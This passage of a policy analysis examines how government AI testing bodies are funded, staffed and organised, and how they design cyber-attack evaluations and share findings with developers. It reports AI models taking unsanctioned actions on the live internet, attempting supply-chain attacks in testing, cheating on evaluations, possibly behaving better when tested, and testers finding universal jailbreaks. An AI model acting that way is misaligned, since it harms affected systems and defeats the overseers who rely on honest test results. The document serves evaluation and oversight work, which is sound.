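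Test results need the same kind of questioning. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 98 of 100 simulated attacks. Someone who has built such monitors will ask who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers knew how the monitor worked, and what the two missed attacks had in common. An AI agent can also behave badly while producing a correct result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Officials who don't know to ask for the full record of the agent's steps would accept the booking as a pass.

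### What the agencies can afford

The US testing centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to write the centre into law would raise that to $20 million. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would require.

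These budgets pay for fewer specialists than one might expect. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports average US pay for a deep-learning engineer of $150,000 from one salary website and $182,000 from another. If the centre paid the higher figure and spent half its budget on salaries, it could employ 27 engineers. On the same assumptions, a $20 million budget would pay for 54 and a $100 million budget for 274. Someone with experience at a leading developer would probably cost more. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

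The other half of the budget has to cover computing power, secure rooms and everything else. At more than $500,000 a day, OpenAI's search of its own records for incidents would use up the centre's annual budget in less than three weeks.

UK AISI has much more money than its US counterpart, though estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the US one, which implies a little under $60 million, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. On either estimate, UK AISI has around twice as much to spend per person, so it can offer better pay, buy more computing power, or both.

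### The US centre's leadership and independence

The US centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Chris Fall, a former Department of Energy official, became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. The permanent post was still vacant in November, when ABC News described the centre, now called CAISSI, as "tiny" and reported that staff had been leaving.

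Two former officials also said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. In October Reuters had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would answer to Kratsios and to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe control moving towards the White House.

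Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since the centre's test of an Anthropic model appears to have had little effect on the government's decision to take the model offline. Critics fear that political officials could alter findings to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to rule out, because no document sets out who can change a report. If a tester concludes a model is dangerous and a White House official disagrees, the tester needs to know whether the official can rewrite the conclusion or only add a comment.

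A testing body can be close to political power and still be effective. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and her institute still finds weaknesses that developers publicly acknowledge. CAISI could get some of the same influence with less risk if a written rule let the White House decide how to respond to a finding, left the wording to the people who ran the test, and required the centre to record any later change.

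Under this arrangement, a developer that tells CAISSI about a dangerous capability now has to assume that the White House will hear of it, perhaps before the testers have worked out how serious it is.

### How many people an agency needs

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs from US agencies that already inspect risky industries. For each agency, they divided the number of people who do auditing work by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, a 2024 figure for the size of the US generative AI industry. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, had about 1,207 people evaluating medical devices, an industry with revenue of about $185 billion. That is 6.5 people per billion dollars, or about 160 for a $25 billion industry, which they widened to a range of 100 to 200.

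The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an industry of $135 billion.

| Industry used for comparison | Staff per $1 billion | AI at $25 billion | AI at $135 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | 6,750–10,800 |
| Aviation | 28.92 | 600–900 | 3,240–4,860 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 13.58 | 250–400 | 1,350–2,160 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 100–200 | 540–1,080 |

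Stein and colleagues put a question mark in the AI row of their table, but in the text they estimate that a country like the United States will need "100s" of auditing staff if the risks remain high and a few companies continue to dominate.

The $135 billion figure is the sum of revenues from two 2026 press reports, both based on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If the reports are right, these two companies now earn 5.4 times as much as the whole US industry did in the original estimate. The method therefore gives an estimate of 5.4 times as many inspectors, even if the number of models to inspect has hardly changed. Stein and colleagues warn that the size of the industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits.

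The choice of revenue figure also distorts the comparison between industries. The aviation ratio uses about $63 billion in aircraft revenue, while the nuclear ratio uses only about $0.36 billion in cybersecurity sales to US plants. Using the plants' electricity sales would have given a far lower ratio. The nuclear inputs also don't produce the published ratio. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 people per billion dollars, which would imply 2,500 staff for the original $25 billion.

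Counting the work is a better approach. Stein and colleagues also asked specialists how much labour each kind of AI test takes, and got 11 responses from people at developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits. For a single model, running standard automated benchmarks takes one to three people for a week. Four more demanding kinds of test could each need 10 to 100 people for a month within a few years, if the risks prove serious:

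- attacks on the model by experts in subjects such as biological weapons
- attempts to draw out hidden abilities and tendencies with special tools
- studies of how people behave when they use the model
- studies of its wider effects on society

All four together would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an agency that put ten models a year through them would need 33 to 333 full-time people. The range is wide and the answers date from 2024, but an agency can narrow the range by recording how long its own tests take. The estimate should also change with the workload, for example when the number of models rises.

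The skills of an agency's staff matter as much as their number. More than 70% of the staff on the FDA's auditing teams are technical specialists. Stein and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of the 50 people the European Commission recruited to supervise large online platforms would be technical. An AI team with the same mix might write an excellent legal request for information but struggle to judge the reply.

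### Six ways to obtain expertise

An agency doesn't have to employ everyone it learns from. The table compares six arrangements by the tacit knowledge they bring.

| Arrangement | Know-how it brings | Who has it when the person leaves | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring | How the recruit's old employer built and tested models | The agency, if the recruit has trained colleagues | Shares in the old employer, or hopes of a job with another |
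| Secondment | Current working methods | Mainly the secondee's employer | The secondee will return to a company the agency examines |
| Advisory panel | Expert judgement on particular questions | The panel's members | Members may have clients or funders among the developers |
| Sandbox | How a product fails and how its makers respond | The officials who supervised the trial, and the company | Officials may grow attached to a product they helped to improve |
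| Licensed private auditor | Testing methods and comparisons between developers | The audit firm | The developer usually pays |
| Embedded assessor | How a developer's live systems and staff work | The assessor's organisation | The assessor wants to keep good relations and future access |

Permanent staff can remember what a developer promised two years ago and notice when its account changes. But their knowledge of the developer's methods starts to go out of date as soon as they stop working there, so an agency also needs newer arrivals. Kratsios wants the US centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service. If 27 engineers each stayed for two years, the centre would lose 13 or 14 of them every year. Having each successor start a month before the engineer leaves would add about 4% to the salary bill. During that month, the two could attend meetings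 with developers together, and the successor could learn which answers to distrust.

Secondment means borrowing someone who keeps their job elsewhere. A secondee from a developer knows how engineers work today, but shouldn't test that developer's models or see its competitors' secrets. They can still build test software or teach officials to read training logs. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofit research bodies, but not from commercial developers.

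An agency can also send an official to work at a developer for six months. This gives the agency more knowledge that it can keep, provided the official returns. The agreement could bar the developer from hiring that person for a year afterwards.

Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up. They are good for deciding what to investigate, since a few experienced engineers can often say which of ten planned tests would waste time. They do little to train staff, because members give their opinions and leave. The agency will learn more if it asks each member for a separate written answer before the panel meets, because a joint statement can hide a disagreement that the agency needs to know about.

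A sandbox is a trial in which a company tests a product while officials watch. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes and protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. If a hospital tested an AI assistant that sorts patients by urgency, officials could see which mistakes nurses caught, how long the developer took to diagnose them, and whether a repair caused new ones, a combination that few documents record.

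Sandboxes suit products with a definite use better than a developer's most advanced internal models. A company can show officials a trial that goes well while its engineers use a more capable model outside the trial. The officials who supervise a trial should leave the approval decision to colleagues, because it may be hard to reject a product after months of helping to fix it.

### The revolving door

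Agencies recruit from developers because few other employers offer the right experience. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, is the US centre's head of AI safety. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

People can also lose a government job partly because they once worked at a developer. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer reports that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the explanation. Conflict-of-interest rules guard against officials favouring a former employer, but they don't protect officials whose former employer has fallen out with the government. A researcher at a company the government dislikes now has to consider the risk of being dismissed within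 days, as well as a pay cut.

Movement from agencies to companies creates a different danger, because an inspector who hopes to work for a developer may avoid embarrassing it. That hope could also make inspectors more demanding, since being demanding shows potential employers how skilled they are. A few appointments at one small centre are too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

Other industries limit these moves by law. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Senior staff at audit firms must also wait a year before taking senior financial posts with a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI auditors and developers, so that someone who has just left a developer would not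 immediately audit it.

Waiting periods make recruitment harder, and AI agencies already struggle to compete on pay. An agency could pay people while they wait, but a paid year off after a three-year tour would raise salary costs by a third. Banning people only from joining developers whose models they tested would be cheaper. The agency should also make recruits disclose any shares in a developer and keep them away from that developer's models until they sell the shares. Charnock and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

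### Assessors inside the developer

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Charnock and colleagues examine the idea in detail. They argue that assessors should get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work, including:

- monitoring software, agents' permissions and copies of models saved during training
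- interviews, relevant meetings and internal messaging channels
- incident reports, agent logs and the company's own safety assessments

A developer that refuses a request for more information would have to give the assessor a specific reason. This matters because assessors often discover what they need only after they start. At Anthropic, for example, METR found a bug that kept the monitor from detecting some agents launched by other agents, and the company fixed it within 24 hours.

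Limited access hampered a second assessment. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two originally planned, investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

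Both companies have since promised outside evaluators more access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. The promises are voluntary, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or drop their evaluations.

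The assessors would work for an outside organisation. Charnock and colleagues want it to have no significant commercial ties to the developer and no payment that depends on its findings. It would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. This limit on redaction would be stricter than the terms at OpenAI, where the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

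Within the developer, the assessor would first report findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person failed to deal with a serious problem, the assessor could take it to the board or another oversight body.

Charnock and colleagues treat reports to a government body as a later extension of the plan, for grave problems that the company's own oversight has failed to resolve. They expect this route to be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary. Until it exists, an agency would get the quarterly report at the same time as everyone else, and the know-how would stay with the assessor's organisation.

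An agency could negotiate for more than this. It could ask the developer to let assessors brief two or three named officials on the unredacted report. It could also second one of its own testers to the assessor's team, which would bring some of the experience back into government. In return, the developer might not have to explain the same systems to two sets of visitors.

Government inspectors already work this way in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps staff on site at the largest ones. The US centre has agreements with five developers, so placing two engineers at each would take ten. At $182,000 each, their salaries would come to $1.8 million, or 18% of the centre's budget.

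The developers would have to consent, and their staff might speak less freely to a government inspector than to someone from a nonprofit. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves even around outside evaluators. After the export order against Anthropic, a federal official at the next desk could make this self-censorship much worse. For the US centre, seconding a tester to a nonprofit's team is probably a more realistic start.

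Assessors who stay at a developer for years may also come to see problems as the developer's staff do. Rotating them would help, but each replacement has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Alternatively, colleagues who have never worked at the developer could periodically review the assessors' findings. This keeps experienced assessors in place and is easier for an organisation with few staff.

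### Private auditors and who checks them

Some experts would leave most inspections to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should not check their own work, and that the public should not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Companies already give financial auditors confidential information, and investors rely on the audit results without seeing that information. Private audit firms could also pay more than a government agency can. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have experience of the work but also a stake in the idea.

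Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them to one where they could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, so even a good private audit would still depend partly on the developer's honesty.

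A regulatory market, an idea Hadfield has developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, goes further. A government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each developer has to hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails.

The main danger is that a developer will choose the most lenient auditor. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that private auditors do poor work when they share interests with the companies they audit. Stein and colleagues would keep public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive tests, such as those that examine a model's internal workings or concern national security. Private firms could check management procedures and run standard benchmarks under public supervision. This division also makes sense for staffing, because only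 a few leading models need close examination but there is a lot of routine checking to do.

Supervising auditors can take more people than the regulator itself assigns to the task. Stein and colleagues counted two people at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, who oversee the auditing of public companies. But those two deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a separate body that inspects the audit firms, and the count excludes its staff. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a firm's accreditation.

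An agency that checks auditors' work has to be able to repeat it. Suppose a private firm runs 40 tests on a model and gets four of them wrong, through carelessness or to please its client. If the agency repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. If it has the staff to repeat only five, the chance falls to about 43%. The agency also needs some people who are as skilled as the auditors, so that it can recognise an error.

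Those people need the auditor's full records as well as the finished report. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators unredacted reports "in some cases". An agency responsible for the auditors should insist on seeing unredacted reports in every case, along with the failed tests and discarded drafts, which are more likely than the final version to show that an auditor was lenient.

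## How agencies produce knowledge themselves

An agency's own tests can be slow and can miss what a firm has known for years. Coglianese and colleagues recount that during its tobacco inquiry in the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked one of its chemistry laboratories to find out whether companies had added nicotine to cigarettes already on sale. The chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got no useful result. They then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have been a source of added nicotine, and again found nothing useful.

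The FDA learned far more from informants in the tobacco industry and from outside records. Tobacco companies had described their methods of controlling nicotine levels in patent applications, where they had good reason to emphasise how well the methods worked. Farmers told investigators about the experimental crops they had grown, probably without realising how the agency would use the information.

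The chemists were trying to work out a manufacturer's decisions from a finished cigarette, while people who had worked in the industry could tell investigators about them directly. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that an agency should usually reproduce what firms already know only as a last resort. An AI agency would make the chemists' mistake if it spent months questioning a finished model to find out whether the developer had filtered its training data, when an engineer could answer in a minute.

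### When an agency should do the work itself

That advice assumes someone in industry has the answer and the agency can trust it. Agencies do better on their own when the relevant knowledge is secret, because intelligence services can help them design tests around methods the services could not describe to a company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security of a simulated network that UK AISI built for testing models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

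Agencies can also compare firms, which is difficult for a developer that can test only its own unreleased models. By December 2025 UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the level of protection varied between companies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Surveys are another way to make comparisons. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed about 1,800 water systems, and sent consultants to collect the data in person from 603 small ones. The response rate was 90% among the small systems and 69% overall, so visits may be worth the expense when firms are unlikely to answer a letter.

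Some questions matter to the public but not to any particular developer. A company has good commercial reasons to find out whether its model writes reliable software, but it gains little from learning how many British employers run networks the model could break into. After UK AISI's latest tests, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Anyone who runs a network can apply that advice, whichever company's model an attacker uses.

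Finally, agencies produce knowledge themselves because a firm's claims may be wrong or incomplete. When the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell Oraflex, it failed to tell the FDA about deaths abroad. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it. Outsiders have doubted AI firms' alarming claims as well as their reassuring ones. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking ability of its Mythos models, and for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI had to compile all the public evidence it could find to assess the dispute.

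OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's more detailed documentation also covers independent tests in which Astra took unapproved actions in simulation. Both accounts could be accurate if they concern different behaviour, but without the outside tests readers would have had only OpenAI's description.

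### From a threat to a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm with the AI model and how. For one evaluation, UK AISI imagined an attacker who had already gained access to a small, weakly defended company network and left the rest of the attack to an AI model. The evaluation tested whether the model could carry out a long attack without human help.

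The testers then had to turn the threat into a task with a clear end point. In their simulation, The Last Ones, the attacker has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include surveying the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and taking software apart to see how it works. The milestones let testers distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that nearly finishes.

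Agencies need to equip a model as well as obtain it, because its performance depends partly on the software and budget it is given. UK AISI ran the model in a standard loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. It gave the model common hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The software condensed the record of earlier work when it grew too long. Performance was still improving at the limit of the budget, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better.

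A model can act differently each time it tries the same task, so testers have to repeat the task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed a 32-step simulation in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was the first model to complete the simulation. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

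A human baseline helps readers judge how difficult the task is. UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. This estimate is weaker evidence than timing several professionals on the same network would be. The institute uses human times more systematically in its "time horizon" tests, where it measures the task length, in the time an expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that the longest of these tasks takes 12 hours, too short to show where the newest models begin to fail. The institute also acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

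In its final report, an agency has to say how far the result extends. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview also could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the institute could conclude little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

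### What ten attempts can show

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the April version, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The best estimate from three successes in ten attempts is a 30% success rate, but a model with a much higher or lower rate could easily have produced the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the evidence reasonably well. The bottom of the range is about 7%, the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten. The top is about 65%, the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

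The same calculation for six out of ten gives a range of 26% to 88%, which overlaps a great deal with the first range. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. The doubling alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower results add to that evidence, since the earlier version had never solved that simulation.

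Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. This need not be prohibitively expensive. UK AISI later ran a harder simulation in which a typical successful attempt cost $168, so 42 such attempts would cost about $7,000.

Ten attempts are enough for some purposes. One genuine success shows that a model can complete the task, and an attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. In five tries, the chance of at least one success is 83% if the model succeeds 30% of the time, and about 30% if it succeeds 7% of the time. Ten failures are weaker evidence, because a model that fails every attempt could still have a success rate as high as 31%.

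These ranges account only for chance, not for the difference between a simulation and a real company, and they are valid only if the attempts were independent and the conditions stayed the same. Running the simulation a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of the success rate, but it wouldn't show how well the model would perform against a security team trying to stop it.

### A harder simulation

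UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the target. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation. In results published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models solved it in every attempt that ran to completion. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

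A success rate of 12 out of 12 has a confidence interval of 74% to 100%, and 11 out of 11 has one of 72% to 100%. The success rates therefore cannot show which Astra model is better, but the run times can help. The median run time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The institute also saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

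A misconfigured router in the test let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login credentials. UK AISI's own review missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The testers had also switched off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The institute disclosed these limits, so readers can see that the models solved a somewhat easier problem than the one it had designed.

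Three months earlier, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private security firm Irregular, had found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". UK AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but the two organisations used different targets, and the router error gave the models a head start. An agency that wants its results to be comparable with those of other evaluators needs to share at least some of its tasks with them.

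### Learning how to reduce the danger

An agency could become extremely good at measuring how dangerous a model is without learning how to reduce the danger. UK AISI's simulations, for example, measure what a model could do to a network, but they don't show how to make the model refuse or how to notice that someone is misusing it.

Testing safeguards gets closer to that. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of a model and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved. But to advise other developers, the agency would also need to know which change caused the improvement, and the best way to find out is to run an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

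In 2025, researchers from UK AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained similar models with and without text about biological threats. The models trained without the text were much harder to teach the dangerous material afterwards, and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The researchers trained their own small models, so they didn't need a developer's permission and could publish the details. They could not establish whether the method works equally well on the largest commercial models, and an agency would need a developer's cooperation to test that.

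Agencies can also pay others to do research. In July 2025, UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Its backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Grants can support work with no commercial use, such as showing that a popular safeguard cannot work. Companies can add money to the fund, but the agency should choose the projects itself, since a developer is unlikely to favour research that might discredit its methods.

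Agencies also produce software. UK AISI has released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, for anyone to use and modify. A university or a smaller country's agency can use it to run the same tests without building everything from scratch, and outsiders can find errors in the code. The institute can publish the software while keeping its most sensitive tasks private.

### Permit a release or require a limited test

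Some harms appear only when people use a model, and then a regulator has to decide how many people should use it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by three economists, propose a policy with two stages:

1. The regulator permits a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Otherwise it allows only a limited release to a set number of users.
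2. After seeing the results, it either approves the model for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

Economists often prefer to tax harmful products so that firms take the harm to other people into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax fails if developers are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic each developer is.

An invented example shows why. A million people would each gain 10 from using a new model, and the developer could charge them that much. Society thinks the model is equally likely to be harmless or to lead each user to cause 70 of harm to other people. The expected harm is 35 per user, so an immediate full release would give society an expected net loss of 25 per user. But if a limited release showed the model to be harmless, everyone could use it in a second period of equal importance. The expected value of finding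 out is 5 per person, because there is a one-half chance of gaining 10.

In the model, a larger test is more likely to give an answer, but each extra user raises the chance by less than the one before. If the chance is the square root of the share of the population in the test, a test with 10,000 people, 1% of the population, has a 10% chance of giving an answer. It costs society 250,000 (10,000 × 25) and brings an expected gain of 500,000 (10% × 5 × 1,000,000), and no other size gives a larger net gain.

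The developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is harmful, and would suffer none of the harm itself. The table shows what the developer would do under three policies.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Chance of an answer | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the harm that occurs | 1,000,000 | 100% | −20 million |
| Tax on the regulator's estimate of the harm | 32,400 | 18% | +90,000 |
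| Limit of 10,000 users | 10,000 | 10% | +250,000 |

Under the first tax, the developer expects to pay 7 per user (10% of 70) and earns 10, so it releases the model to everyone at once. The second tax charges it 35 per user from the start. It loses 25 on each test user, but it is 90% sure that the test will go well and let it sell to the whole market, so it runs a test more than three times as large as it should be.

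The regulator could correct this by raising the tax to 55, which would lead this developer to test on 10,000 people. But under the same tax, a developer that shared society's view of the risk would test on only about 3,100. The right tax therefore depends on what each developer believes, and asking them doesn't help, because optimists would pay a higher tax and so have a reason to feign pessimism. With a limit of 10,000 users, both developers would test on all 10,000 despite their different beliefs, because each makes money on every permitted user.

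The advantage of the limit depends most on the regulator being able to reverse a release. If it cannot, as with a model that people have already downloaded, a test cannot inform a later decision, and the regulator can only permit or forbid the model at the outset. The advantage also depends on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so that a test on 1% of the population can do at most 1% of the harm of a full release. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but not for a model that could help a single user cause a disaster.

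Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society and don't change their minds because a regulator disagrees. They judge the outcome by society's estimate of the risk. If the regulator overestimates the risk, its limit could needlessly keep a useful model from people.

Guerreiro and colleagues also treat the disagreement as honest. Neither side knows how harmful the model is, and the test produces evidence that both can see. In the ratchet effect, by contrast, the firm hides what it knows. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making firms pay for actual damage can work well if developers know much more than regulators and the two sides otherwise agree. It works less well if a company can go bankrupt before paying for a large accident, because it then ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. The two-stage policy still works in that case.

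Developers sometimes limit a release without an order from a regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026 before any wider release. In their model, an unregulated developer will run a test if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself, but the test will include more people than society would want. An agency can reduce the risk of a limited release by first running simulations, which expose no members of the public to the AI system.

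### When tests mislead or do harm

Government tests can cause incidents. In July 2026 UK AISI found that models under test had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. An agency that tests hacking ability runs models that may be able to damage other people's systems, so it needs the same monitoring and incident reporting it would expect of a developer.

The incident also shows why small tests often miss occasional misbehaviour. If a model acts this way in 10 of every 122 runs, a test of ten runs has about a 43% chance of missing it.

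UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access and monitored the models' actions separately, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Removing internet access protects people outside the test but makes it less realistic, because a real attacker could let the model look things up online.

Models also break the rules of a test in ways that make them seem more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another UK AISI study did this in some of their runs. Testers therefore have to read the record of each success before counting it. In a ten-run test, counting one invalid success raises the estimated success rate by ten percentage points.

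An agency that depends on developers for access to models may also have to leave some out of its comparisons. Because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, any comparison the institute publishes may lack some of the most important models. Readers could mistake the most capable model in the comparison for the most capable in existence. The agency should list the models it asked for and did not get.

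Models that recognise a test and behave better during it would undermine the two-stage policy as well as laboratory evaluations. In the invented example, suppose that all the harmless models pass the test, and that a fifth of the harmful ones also pass by behaving well during it. One in six of the models that pass would then be harmful. The expected harm from a model that had passed would be almost 12 per user, more than the benefit of 10, so the regulator should still refuse it.

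Testers can make their simulations more realistic, for example by copying the untidy files and interruptions of an ordinary office. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday use, and treat a large difference as a warning. The agency needs the developer's usage records to make that comparison.

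## Turning what the agency learns into safer systems

An agency that has found a weakness in a model, or a safeguard that works, can tell the developer, pass the lesson to other developers, write it into a requirement or share it with other governments. The best public evidence that AI systems changed as a result is about feedback to the developer, and most of that evidence comes from developers themselves.

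### Feedback to the developer

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described its joint testing with CAISI and UK AISI, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. Its testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have reported the flaws as minor, and OpenAI would have had little reason to fix them quickly.

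UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its usage rules and retrained some of its classifiers, the AI systems that flag dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of change or how long the fixes took.

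Anthropic gives no totals or repair times either, but it reports one unusually large change. After government testers found a general way around its safeguards, the company restructured them, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The restructuring would count the same as a small patch in a tally of repairs, although it protects against a whole class of attacks.

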